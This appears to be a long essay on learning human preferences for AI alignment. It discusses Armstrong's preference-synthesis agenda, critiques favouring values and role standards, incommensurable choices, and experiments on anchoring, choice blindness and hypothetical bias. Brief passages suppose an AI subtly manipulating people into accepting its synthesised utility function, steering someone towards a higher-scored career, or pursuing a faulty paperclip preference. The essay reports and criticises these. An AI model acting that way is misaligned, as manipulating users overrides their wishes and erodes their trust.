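The strong wish halves the weight of scrolling and reverses the ranking, while the weak one lowers that weight slightly and leaves the ranking unchanged. Ana's wish needs a weight above 1 to change the ranking, because scrolling was ahead by 1. A passing thought about her own character therefore can't override something she cares about a great deal, as it could if the highest-level desire always won. In Armstrong's example, a vague wish to live by some formal standard needn't override a strong love for a particular person. Even after the strong wish is counted, scrolling keeps a weight of 2, whereas Frankfurt would give a rejected desire no weight.

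Adding the preferences also makes compromises easy to find. Suppose half an hour online followed by bed gives Ana 90% of the rest and half of the fun. It scores 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 = 4.7, which beats both other evenings. It still scores highest if her wish is weak (4.5) or strong (3.7). Armstrong thinks very few human preferences are exact opposites, so there is nearly always an option like this. If he is right, mistakes in the weights will often matter less than failing to think of the half-hour option.

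Adding up preferences can go wrong, though, if even one is badly defined. One commenter imagined a thousand weak preferences, one of which has a faulty definition that gives an enormous score to a world full of paperclips. The AI would then fill the world with paperclips, however sensible the other 999 were. Armstrong agreed, and said a "soft minimum" would be better than a sum. This scores an outcome mostly by the preference it satisfies worst, so a huge gain on one can't make up for ruining the others. He already used it for preferences about what sort of person to be, which he thinks are more fragile than preferences about the world. If Ana wants to be both a good mother and a good friend, she probably wouldn't accept failing completely at one in exchange for excelling at the other.

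The common scale also causes problems. One method Armstrong uses compares the most a person could do to satisfy a preference with the most she could do to frustrate it. Wei Dai objected that an AI would then assign different values to two people who differ only in ability. Dai also thought people would almost certainly regret Armstrong's plan to set the scale once and never redo it. Armstrong conceded that the method has no especially nice properties, but he knew of none that did better.

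### Preferences about the method

Some meta-preferences are about the synthesis itself. The toy robot, for example, may want its less consistent preferences to count for less, so the AI subtracts from each weight its standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied. Suppose Ana wants the same, ignoring her wish about the phone. If her answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 for rest and 1.5 for scrolling, the weight on rest falls from 3 to 2.7 and the weight on scrolling from 4 to 2.5. Sleep now wins, even though nobody has criticised scrolling.

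In Armstrong's method, such a wish only partly replaces the default method. The AI takes a weighted average of the two methods' results. With equal weights, rest gets (3 + 2.7) / 2 = 2.85 and scrolling gets (4 + 2.5) / 2 = 3.25, so scrolling wins again. The designer chooses the default's weight, and here that choice determines what Ana supposedly prefers. Armstrong admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, but he hopes that any reasonable choice will lead to an acceptable result, even if the results differ.

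*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is less optimistic about letting people influence the method. It argues that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI took them literally. Ana might say that her long-term goals should always come first, without having thought about what living that way would be like. Armstrong's weights offer some protection, since her other preferences would still count, but an AI would still have to find out whether she holds that principle as firmly as she states it.

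### Why construct it now

People's preferences are far from being a utility function, and Armstrong wants to construct one mainly for the sake of stability. Someone whose preferences run in a circle, like the stamp collector's, will probably notice after a few trades and stop. But she will stop at whichever stamp she happens to have, so what she ends up with depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects people to gain more control over their own minds, and thinks that similar pressures will then push their preferences towards a utility function anyway. He would rather construct a good one at the start than leave the result to chance.

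For a related reason, Armstrong doesn't ask what people would want after long reflection. A person's values are in reflective equilibrium when she approves of them by their own standards, but they can be very far from the values she started with. Someone with no preferences at all would also be in equilibrium. Armstrong imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and keeps changing himself to become so. He comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally gets rid of people because they harm mountains. Each version of him approves of the next. Armstrong's construction instead stays close to what the person prefers now and corrects her factual mistakes.

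*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) connects the two approaches by treating the conditions that define idealised preferences, such as full information, as meta-preferences. Armstrong's synthesis can therefore count a person's strong wish to be guided by her reflective self, without imposing that guidance on someone who doesn't care about it.

Stated and revealed preferences remain useful as indirect evidence, and Armstrong thinks an AI can learn why each one fails. What people say is misleading when they have a reason to lie, and what they choose is misleading when they reason badly. A list of known failures wouldn't help the AI with one nobody had foreseen. If it learns why people overstate their church attendance, it can recognize that Ana may also be misreporting her sleep to her doctor.

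### Concepts that stop working

Extending a preference to new situations may require an AI to solve some very hard philosophical problems. Wei Dai says he values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Grouping similar comparisons seems unlikely to answer this. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not answer it, but replied that the difficulty belongs to symbol grounding, an earlier stage of his scheme. Moving the problem to that stage does not make it easier to solve.

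The toy robot faces a simple version of this problem when purple cubes arrive. It could ignore them, treat them as partly red cubes, or sort them into their own bin. All three policies are consistent with its old preferences. In a more disturbing example, Armstrong imagines that someone breeds people who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Most people object to slavery partly because slaves don't choose it, and assume that what people want and what they enjoy roughly match, but neither assumption holds in this case.

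Asking what a person would think in the new situation doesn't always help. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers someone who isn't poor but might become so. Her future preferences could depend on whether she lost her money through medical bills, alcoholism or one bad investment, so there may be no single view she would have if she were poor. The AI might also influence which of these happened. Armstrong advises giving less weight to judgements about strange situations, and avoiding situations where people's moral categories break down. The future could still differ from the present; the world of *Star Trek* would be fine, because its characters face choices that its viewers understand.

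Armstrong later worked on this part of the problem, calling it concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compares it to what happened in physics when experiments undermined the assumptions behind old concepts. An old concept can have one real successor or several. If "being with a friend" has several successors in a world of convincing virtual reality, an AI can find them all and still need a person to say which one she cares about.

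Another, broader complaint is that Armstrong's scheme has too many hand-designed parts. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* compares it to early image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features that seemed sensible to them, until large models with more computing power did better without most of those features. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the comparison fails because researchers can check whether a program has recognised a cat, but they have no list of people's true preferences to check a synthesis against. More data therefore can't show that a synthesis has simplified those preferences too much.

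Both points seem right, but they apply to different parts of the scheme. Language models have learned a great deal about everyday concepts without anyone grounding the symbols by hand, so designers can probably leave much of that work to training. But training alone doesn't determine how much Ana's wish about the phone should count against her enjoyment of it.

### Is a utility function the right form?

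*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions don't account for the possibility that some of a person's values can't be measured against each other. This objection would apply to the formula for Ana's evening, which assumes that some amount of scrolling makes up for any loss of rest. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) proposes an objective that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. When a user can't say which of two outcomes is better, many systems record her as indifferent or ignore the answer. A system with gaps in its ranking could instead ask her, do nothing, or look for a third option that is clearly better.

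*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) examines a different structure, a ranked list of utility functions in which the second only breaks ties in the first. The paper applies this to an AI that should let a person shut it down, but the structure also suits some ordinary preferences. Ana may want a call from her children's school to get through at any hour, whatever it does to her sleep. A weighted sum can reproduce this preference only if the call gets a large enough weight, and an AI that learned the weight from her choices might set it too low.

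Armstrong answers that utility functions can express almost anything. A strict rule becomes a function that gives 1 for keeping the rule and 0 for breaking it, and a function that takes account of the order of events can express a preference that depends on that order. But this weakens his own argument, because if a utility function can reproduce every accident of the order in which Ana meets her options, merely having one doesn't protect her from those accidents. The protection depends on which function the designers choose. Gaps in the ranking do little harm when an assistant manages one person's phone and can ask her again tomorrow. But Armstrong had in mind an AI that might reshape the world, where a question left open could be settled permanently by chance.

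### Bigots and circular wishes

Armstrong accepts that synthesising a bigot's preferences would produce a bigoted utility function. The synthesis would remove a prejudice that rests entirely on a false belief and weaken one that the person wishes he didn't have, but it wouldn't improve someone who knows the facts and is content with his hatred. Armstrong aims to describe one person's preferences, and he leaves it to a later stage to decide how far other people should have to put up with them.

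At that stage he would remove preferences for other people to suffer. The boundary is hard to draw, since someone who enjoys winning at chess also mildly enjoys the other player's loss. Dropping every preference about other people would go too far because, as *Combining individual preference utility functions* points out, these include the wish that others have basic human rights as well as the wish to spread one's religion. Deciding which ones to keep takes a separate moral judgement, as it did for Harsanyi, but Armstrong's two stages at least make that judgement explicit.

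Preferences that refer to themselves cause a more technical problem. "Give simple principles less weight" is itself a simple principle, so it reduces its own weight, while "give simple principles more weight" keeps increasing its own. Armstrong prevents such loops by ranking meta-preferences and letting each affect only those below it. This guarantees an answer, but it leaves out any wish that refers to itself. Most people could probably do without the wishes about simplicity, but another self-referring wish is very common.

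### "No, that isn't what I want"

If the AI tells Ana what she really prefers, Armstrong expects her to reject almost any answer because a machine worked it out. He regards this reluctance as a perfectly good meta-preference, which nearly everyone has to some degree, and sums it up as "The best synthesis process is the one that wasn't used." But he has no way to include it, and changing the answer doesn't help because she would object to the new one for the same reason. He compares this problem to the self-referring statements that the logician Kurt Gödel used to show the limits of formal systems.

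His more promising suggestion is to involve the person in building their preferences. Ana could see that the assistant has given rest a weight of 3 and scrolling a weight of 4, say that this is absurd, and explain why. She might accept a result she had helped to make, even if it was close to one she would otherwise have rejected.

Armstrong also raised the possibility that an AI with a safe enough utility function might subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the result instead, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust it less. The commenter's approach is better even by Armstrong's own standards. Ana's wish that the assistant never secretly alter her is one of the preferences in the synthesis, and an assistant that manipulated her into accepting the result would override that wish.

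Even if she can edit the weights, she may set them differently at noon and at midnight. She may also want to keep changing and become a better person in ways she can't yet describe. A fixed utility function can allow for new skills and new facts, and Armstrong shows that some of what people call moral growth consists of these. He admits that people, including him, mean more than this by moral growth, and that he can't yet say how continued improvement would differ from random drift.

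## Values, reasons and roles in place of preferences

Armstrong's finished utility function would show how much better one evening is for Ana than another, but not why. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an AI most needs to learn the reasons behind people's preferences. They accept that preferences are evidence of what people care about, but they don't think an AI should aim to satisfy those preferences.

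They call the view they oppose "preferentist" and attribute four theses to it:

- People act, at least roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
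- To serve one person, an AI should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- To serve many people, an AI should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that most work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with people's goals or values, assumes at least two of these.

### What 94 papers meant by "values"

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common the view is. The researchers started from four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that dealt with value alignment more than in passing. Two researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defined values and whether it treated them as preferences or as principles.

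They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences represented values in 82% of the papers, while principles did in only 9%. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87%, and 91% didn't specify whose values were meant.

The method probably inflates some of these figures. Three of the four starting papers are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them are more likely than others to use preferences. The readers also disagreed fairly often. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at about 85%, but the rates they list for individual questions average about 70%. Readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their kappa was only 0.22, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The result for preferences is more reliable, with 85.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.47. Even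 allowing for a lot of error, preferentism was clearly a common approach in this literature.

### Preferences as the result of reasoning

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the thesis that people act to satisfy their preferences, arguing that decisions do not start with preferences. They propose a model with three stages. Suppose Ana gets a message from a friend at eleven at night. She first evaluates her options separately on several measures, such as how much rest she would get, how much fun she would have and whether she would be a good friend. She then works out how much each of these counts tonight, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call commensurating. Rest might count most before an early flight, and friendship when her friend is in trouble. She may be unable to rank some of the options. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking she has.

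The second stage produces a preference. An assistant that recorded only Ana's preferences would know that she answers messages only on some nights. If it had learned her reasons, it could predict that she would also get out of bed to answer the door for the same friend.

Hausman could accept most of this, since he thinks a person's preference already reflects everything that matters to their choice. Economists could also treat rest, fun and friendship as inputs to a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard that as a reasonable first attempt, but point out that many values aren't features a machine can simply measure. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, an observer has to work out what someone was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it.

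Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to replace the assumption that people choose well apart from random noise. Their alternative is what psychologists call resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. They suggest that this could avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it involves trying to interpret people as rational. It would exclude the explanation in which Ana always pursues the opposite of what she wants. But it does so by assuming that she does the best she can within her limits, which is also a normative assumption, though an attractive one.

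### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and this seems wrong. If the law firm offered her another 500 dollars a year, she would prefer that to the original legal job, but she would be no closer to choosing between law and music.

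Philosophers call such options incommensurable, though Chang (2013) says in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that they have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal. The small pay rise is the usual test for this.

No utility function can represent her preferences. Write u(law) and u(music) for the numbers it gives the two careers, and u(law+) for law with the pay rise. There are only three possibilities:

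- If u(law) > u(music), she prefers law, but she doesn't.
- If u(music) > u(law), she prefers music, but she doesn't.
- If u(law) = u(music), then u(law+) > u(music), because u(law+) > u(law). So she prefers law with the pay rise to music, but she doesn't.

Armstrong's answer that utility functions can express almost anything doesn't help here. A utility function can reproduce her choice, whichever career she picks, but it always includes a ranking that she doesn't have. An AI that used it might steer her towards the career with the higher utility.

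Perhaps one career is better for her and she doesn't know which. A small pay rise wouldn't sway someone in that position either, so the test can't rule this out. Wang replies with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. Even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still have been hard. Wang reports that most philosophers who work on the subject agree. The disagreement matters to an assistant because more research would help someone who lacks information but might waste the student's time.

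Defenders of utility functions also argue that gaps in a ranking make people easy to exploit, like the stamp collector with circular preferences. Suppose the woman has the better-paid legal job. She doesn't prefer it to music, so she might swap it for the musical career, then swap that for the original legal job, and end up with a job she likes less than the one she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, answer that she can refuse any option that is worse than one she has already turned down, which would rule out the second swap. She can therefore protect herself without maximising expected utility, even if the thesis is that rationality requires it. Maximising expected utility also doesn't help her decide which preferences are worth having.

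### Several sets of weights

Wang suggests that an AI could represent a hard choice with several utility functions, each with slightly different weights, and recommend an option only if it ranks highest under all of them. Suppose a career in law scores 8 for income and 3 for artistic satisfaction, while a career in music scores 4 and 8. One function weights the two criteria equally, which puts music ahead by 6 to 5.5. The other gives income 60% of the weight, which puts law ahead by 6 to 5.6, so the AI would recommend neither.

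| Legal career | Equal weights: law, music | 60% on income: law, music | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is (income 8) | 5.5, 6.0 | 6.0, 5.6 | None |
| Small pay rise (income 8.2) | 5.6, 6.0 | 6.12, 5.6 | None |
| Large pay rise (income 10) | 6.5, 6.0 | 7.2, 5.6 | Law |

This matches how people treat such choices, because a small rise in pay doesn't usually settle them but a large one can. But someone has to decide which weights to include. If the designer adds a third function that gives income a weight of only 40%, music scores 6.4 and even the best-paid legal career scores 5.8, so the AI no longer recommends law. Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it.

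An AI couldn't learn the right range just by watching people choose. In Wang's example, someone goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. She may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily because she couldn't rank the two cities, or thought about it until she formed a preference. A survey could include the answer "I can't compare them", but Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell this from being unsure or not minding.

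### Recording what someone pays attention to

Edelman and colleagues propose that AI systems represent values directly, in what they call thick models of value. Philosophers call an evaluative concept thick if it also describes something, as "humour" and "health" do. "Preferable" is thin, because it doesn't describe what makes an option better.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely means to something else. If you are picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, you want one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy is a value in this sense, because it's part of what you care about in the friendship.

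Each value is recorded on a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person attends to when choosing. Two people who value honesty can have quite different cards. One person's card might list precise wording, details that give a full picture, and openings for the other person to contribute. The other's might list whether her words match what she feels, and chances to speak from the heart even when it is risky. An AI that knew only that both people value honesty might give the second person a careful list of caveats when she wanted a frank admission.

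A card for Ana might be called "Being there for friends" and list signs that a friend is doing worse than she admits and moments when a quick reply would help. The table compares this card with a rating and a rule when the friend whose marriage is breaking up writes to Ana at midnight.

| What the assistant has | Example | What it would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| A rating | One star for last night's two hours online | Hold the message back, since late phone use scored badly |
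| A rule | No phone after eleven | Hold the message back |
| A values card | "Being there for friends" | Let the message through and keep the video feed closed |

A better rule could make an exception for this friend, but Ana would have to think of it first. The card shows what such exceptions are for. Rules in plain language can also be too vague. Edelman and colleagues point out that an AI told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Cards are more specific, but a language model still has to interpret them, and they can conflict. If Ana has another card about time when nobody needs anything from her, the assistant still has to decide which card matters more at midnight.

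Klingefjord and colleagues tested their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed participants about how an AI should respond to difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people first suggested responses such as quoting the Bible against abortion. On reflection, they said they would attend to whether she could consult people she trusted who had more life experience. Participants also judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. A value counts as wiser if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, for example because it clarified what was important about the other or balanced it with something else.

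This is one answer to Armstrong's open question about how moral growth differs from drift. It doesn't fully remove his worry, because the man who came to value rocks as much as people might have thought he was becoming wiser at every step.

About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the result was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. This is encouraging for a method applied to such a divisive subject. But people can be satisfied with a card because it flatters them. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on the results for later work, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

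### What a good assistant would do

Even a good record of someone's values doesn't settle what an AI should do when their preferences change. If Ana changes her mind because she has learned something, the assistant can follow the better-informed preference. But if her tastes drift or she takes up a new way of life, the old and new preferences may be equally well informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI, so the assistant may even have caused the change.

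Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore reject the thesis that serving someone means satisfying their preferences. They think an AI should meet standards that suit its role, and that a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do. It would allow for being wrong about what Ana wants, and wouldn't assume that she likes the same things at work and at home. If she faced a choice like the one between law and music, it would help her understand the options and leave the decision to her. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people on her behalf. Like Sugden's opportunity criterion, these standards don't require a complete ranking of her options.

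They argue that developers already train chatbots in roughly this way, whatever they call it. The people who rate answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which is different from saying which answer they would enjoy. Their ratings are evidence about a standard. (Personal tastes in length and formatting may still affect those ratings, as they did in the study by Chen and colleagues.)

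Wang objects that role standards can also lead to incommensurable options. Suppose Ana asks her assistant at noon to lock her phone at 11 p.m., then at midnight asks the assistant to unlock it. A good assistant respects people's decisions and also helps them keep to their plans. It isn't obvious how to weigh these against each other, and the standard "be a good assistant" doesn't settle it.

When an AI system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its standards. Their example is a chatbot that can write out copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy this, so adding up their preferences would favour allowing it. Under a negotiated standard, copyright holders might have a veto. Where real negotiations are impractical, an AI could follow the standards that people would probably agree on.

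*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferentism, but objects that people with bad values may agree on bad standards. If everyone in Ana's household, including Ana, believes that a mother needs no time to herself, they could agree that her assistant should discourage her from taking any. The paper proposes a fixed minimum standard that no AI may violate, with room for disagreement above it. This might protect Ana, but someone would have to decide what the minimum includes and defend it to those who disagree.

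### Do preferences come back?

A defender of preferences can ask why a good assistant should respect Ana's decisions. If the reason is that people want assistants to respect their decisions, then preferences justify the standard after all. Negotiation seems to confirm this, since people negotiate for what they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that the parties to a fair agreement owe each other reasons and can't just report how strongly they want something. The users who would enjoy free stories may have a strong combined preference but a weak reason to override the writers' claim to their work, so weighing reasons differs from adding up preferences. But somebody has to judge which reasons are good, as Harsanyi did when he excluded envy and malice.

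Values are also no easier to observe than preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to interviews too. Klingefjord and colleagues think their cards are somewhat harder to fake than slogans, because only someone who regularly acts on a value knows what it is like to attend to the things a card describes. This may stop people from repeating a political line, but Ana could still describe the attentive friend she would like to be. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises researchers for rarely addressing the difference between values and preferences, and warns that neither is necessarily stable or easy to elicit.

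Edelman and colleagues reply that no one can learn preferences efficiently without a theory of values either, because there are endless pairs of options to ask about and an interviewer has to know which ones matter. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, she might ask whether they would tell the truth when lying would be kinder. She would choose that question only because she already had some idea of what integrity is. This is a good argument against treating preferences as neutral data, but it doesn't show that anyone has the right theory of values.

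The critics' advice solves part of the original problem. An assistant that follows it doesn't have to invent a ranking of careers for someone who has none, and is more likely to recognise which midnight messages matter. The rest of the problem remains in a different form, because designers now have to choose a range of weights instead of a single set, and a standard of good assistance instead of a preference to satisfy. Those choices may be easier to make well, because people can discuss a standard openly and Ana can say in advance how she wants it to apply to her. But if she then asks for her phone at midnight and says she has changed her mind, the assistant still has to decide whether to unlock it.

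## Experiments on whether words and choices report a lasting preference

When Ana asks for her phone at midnight and says she has changed her mind, she may be reporting something she has wanted all day, or she may be making up her mind as she speaks. Economists who purify preferences expect to find fairly stable preferences behind people's words and choices, even if errors often hide them. Many psychologists think people often have no preference until they are asked or have to choose, and then construct one from whatever is on their minds. If the psychologists are right, Armstrong's proposal to build Ana's preferences is much easier to justify.

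Experiments can partly test whether people's words and choices report a lasting preference. If they do, irrelevant details shouldn't change people's answers much, and people should notice when someone hands them the opposite of what they picked.

### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. The students said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random draw decided whether an answer led to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer carefully.

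| Average maximum price | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

The students with the highest numbers offered about three times as much as those with the lowest, so the amounts were arbitrary. Yet more than 95% of all the students ranked the items sensibly, valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the other one.

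Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that a buyer has only a rough range of prices in mind for each wine, say $5 to $30 for the average one and $10 to $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so she could as easily accept it as refuse it. If she agrees to pay $25 for the average wine, she has to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later answers are consistent with one another, but they depend on a first answer that could have gone the other way.

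This is a problem for anyone who infers preferences from consistent choices, as Samuelson did. A shopper who remembers her earlier choices and sticks to them can satisfy his axiom even if her first choice was arbitrary. A utility function that fits her purchases may therefore not represent anything she wanted before she made them.

The students may not have known what the products were like or what shops charged for them, so Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no shop price. They played it to 132 people for 30 seconds so that everyone knew what it was like. They then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When people later named the least they would accept to hear more of the noise, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents.

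People may not know whether they like something. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people who had already sampled an experience had no settled sense of whether it was good or bad.

### What the replications changed

Psychologists call a number that affects later answers in this way an anchor. Three economists, Maniadis, Tufano and List, repeated the noise experiment and reported that the replication had failed. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. In the replication, participants with the high anchor asked for 29% more than those with the low one. That gap was much smaller than in the original experiment, but the replication's 116 participants were too few to settle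 whether it had failed.

In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something. The average correlation between the anchor and the price people named was 0.27, so the anchor accounted for about 7% of the variation in prices. In the experiment with social security numbers, the correlations ran from 0.32 to 0.52, or 10% to 27% of the variation. Later studies tended to find smaller effects. Anchors related to the product, such as a price another person had supposedly paid, correlated about twice as strongly with the prices people named as random anchors did.

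That difference suggests people may treat the anchor as a hint. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, tested this by making it obvious that the anchor meant nothing. Each of their 316 participants received a bottle of wine and rolled a ten-sided die twice to set a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell the wine for that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. This lowest price averaged €6.07 among people who had rolled high and €5.79 among people who had rolled low, a difference chance could easily explain.

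Ioannidis and colleagues also looked at earlier experiments with real payments. They found no effect where people could see that the anchor was random, and a sizeable one elsewhere. They did not class social security numbers as clearly random, because about a third of participants in one earlier study said they had thought the number was informative. Li and colleagues had counted such numbers as random, which may be why they still found a correlation of 0.21 for random anchors. Only two papers, including the one by Ioannidis and colleagues, had used clearly random anchors, so the evidence for no effect is limited. But it agrees with the largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds. That review found a large overall effect, which shrinks or disappears when the number is random.

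The replications therefore make people look less irrational than the original experiment did. If someone raises her offer for a keyboard because she takes $80 as a hint about its price, she has changed a belief, but she may like the keyboard as much as before. Still, a hint would have little effect on someone who already had an exact figure in mind, so people don't have exact figures for most things.

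An assistant's numbers are more likely than a dice roll to sway people's answers, because people expect them to mean something. If the assistant asks Ana whether she would give up an hour online for 20 more minutes of sleep, she may take the question as advice about a reasonable trade. Armstrong's method needs numbers like these to weigh rest against scrolling.

### Defending a choice you didn't make

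In 2005, the Swedish psychologist Petter Johansson, with Lars Hall and others, showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of 15 rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other one. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) reports that the 120 students failed to object to 308 of 354 swaps, or 87%. Many explained why they had preferred the face they had actually rejected. UCF's *Thinking and Intelligence* adds that people voiced a suspicion later in about another 10% of cases. When the researchers described the trick, most of the students were confident they would have noticed it.

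Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. They and others later found it with tastes and smells, and with moral and political opinions. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) links it to the anchoring experiments, because in both an accident may start a pattern that people then keep up.

Choice blindness can also be used to test whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate some paintings, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. As Johansson (2013) explains, critics showed that a rise in the chosen painting's rating could be a statistical artefact. If the first ratings were slightly inaccurate, people would tend to choose the painting they already liked more, and a second rating would reveal this even if their taste hadn't changed. A swap avoids this problem because the person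 actually chose the other option. Johansson's group found that people's later preferences did shift after a swap.

However, people may notice the swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with 64 participants, using a computer that sometimes displayed the picture the participant had rejected. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to mark the pairs where it had happened.

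With colour photographs, people objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Nine of the ten people who never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of them said they had gone along with it and given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. Even when people said nothing, their pupils widened more at the wrong pictures than at the right ones, which is a common sign of surprise.

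Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report. That figure comes mostly from the photographs. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had objected to out loud, so the memory test must have missed some of what they noticed. In the photograph task, people guessed which picture had scored higher in a competition, which makes it an odd test of whether they know their own taste. Grassi and colleagues accept that the results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks, though they expect people to stay silent in those too.

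So a failure to object is weak evidence that someone had no preference. Whether or not people notice the swap, the reasons they give are a problem for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want AI systems to learn people's reasons. Someone who can fluently explain a choice she knows she didn't make can presumably do the same for a choice whose real causes she has forgotten. If an assistant tells Ana that she kept her phone last night because she wanted company, she may agree and add details, but the assistant will have learned very little about why she kept it.

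The difficulty is smaller when the options matter. In the experiment with faces, people objected less often when the two faces were about equally attractive, and in both experiments they objected less often when they had been unsure of their choice. An assistant could probably convince Ana that she had picked one cooking video over another, but it would have more trouble convincing her that she had chosen to miss her friend's message.

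### Promised payments and real ones

Even people with a settled preference may misreport it. Economists can measure part of this error by asking some people what they would pay for a product and making others actually pay. In a common method for real payments, a buyer states her maximum price, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than her maximum, she has to buy the product at that price. Otherwise, she can't buy it. Her best strategy is to state her true maximum, because a lower figure could lose her a purchase she would have been happy with, and a higher one could force her to overpay.

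In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) combined 77 studies of this kind and found that, on average, people said they would pay 21% more than they really would. This overstatement, called hypothetical bias, was larger for expensive products. One likely reason is that an imaginary payment doesn't have to fit into anyone's budget. The gap is wider in surveys that ask people to value things like environmental protection. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* uses 462 observations from 87 valuation studies and finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

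Schmidt and Bijmolt found that estimates of what people would pay overstated the real amount by about 10 percentage points more when they were based on choices between imaginary products with different prices than when people were asked directly. Many researchers had expected such choices to reduce this overstatement, because choosing between products is closer to real shopping than naming a figure. A choice without consequences is therefore not obviously better evidence than a statement, and may be worse.

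An assistant also could not apply a single correction to everything people say. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues point out in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* that hypothetical bias can go in either direction. For example, surveys usually suggest that people value saving travel time less than their real journeys imply. Most of the comparisons Haghani and colleagues reviewed took their "real" choices from experiments with some real consequences, and only seven used people's ordinary behaviour when nobody was visibly watching.

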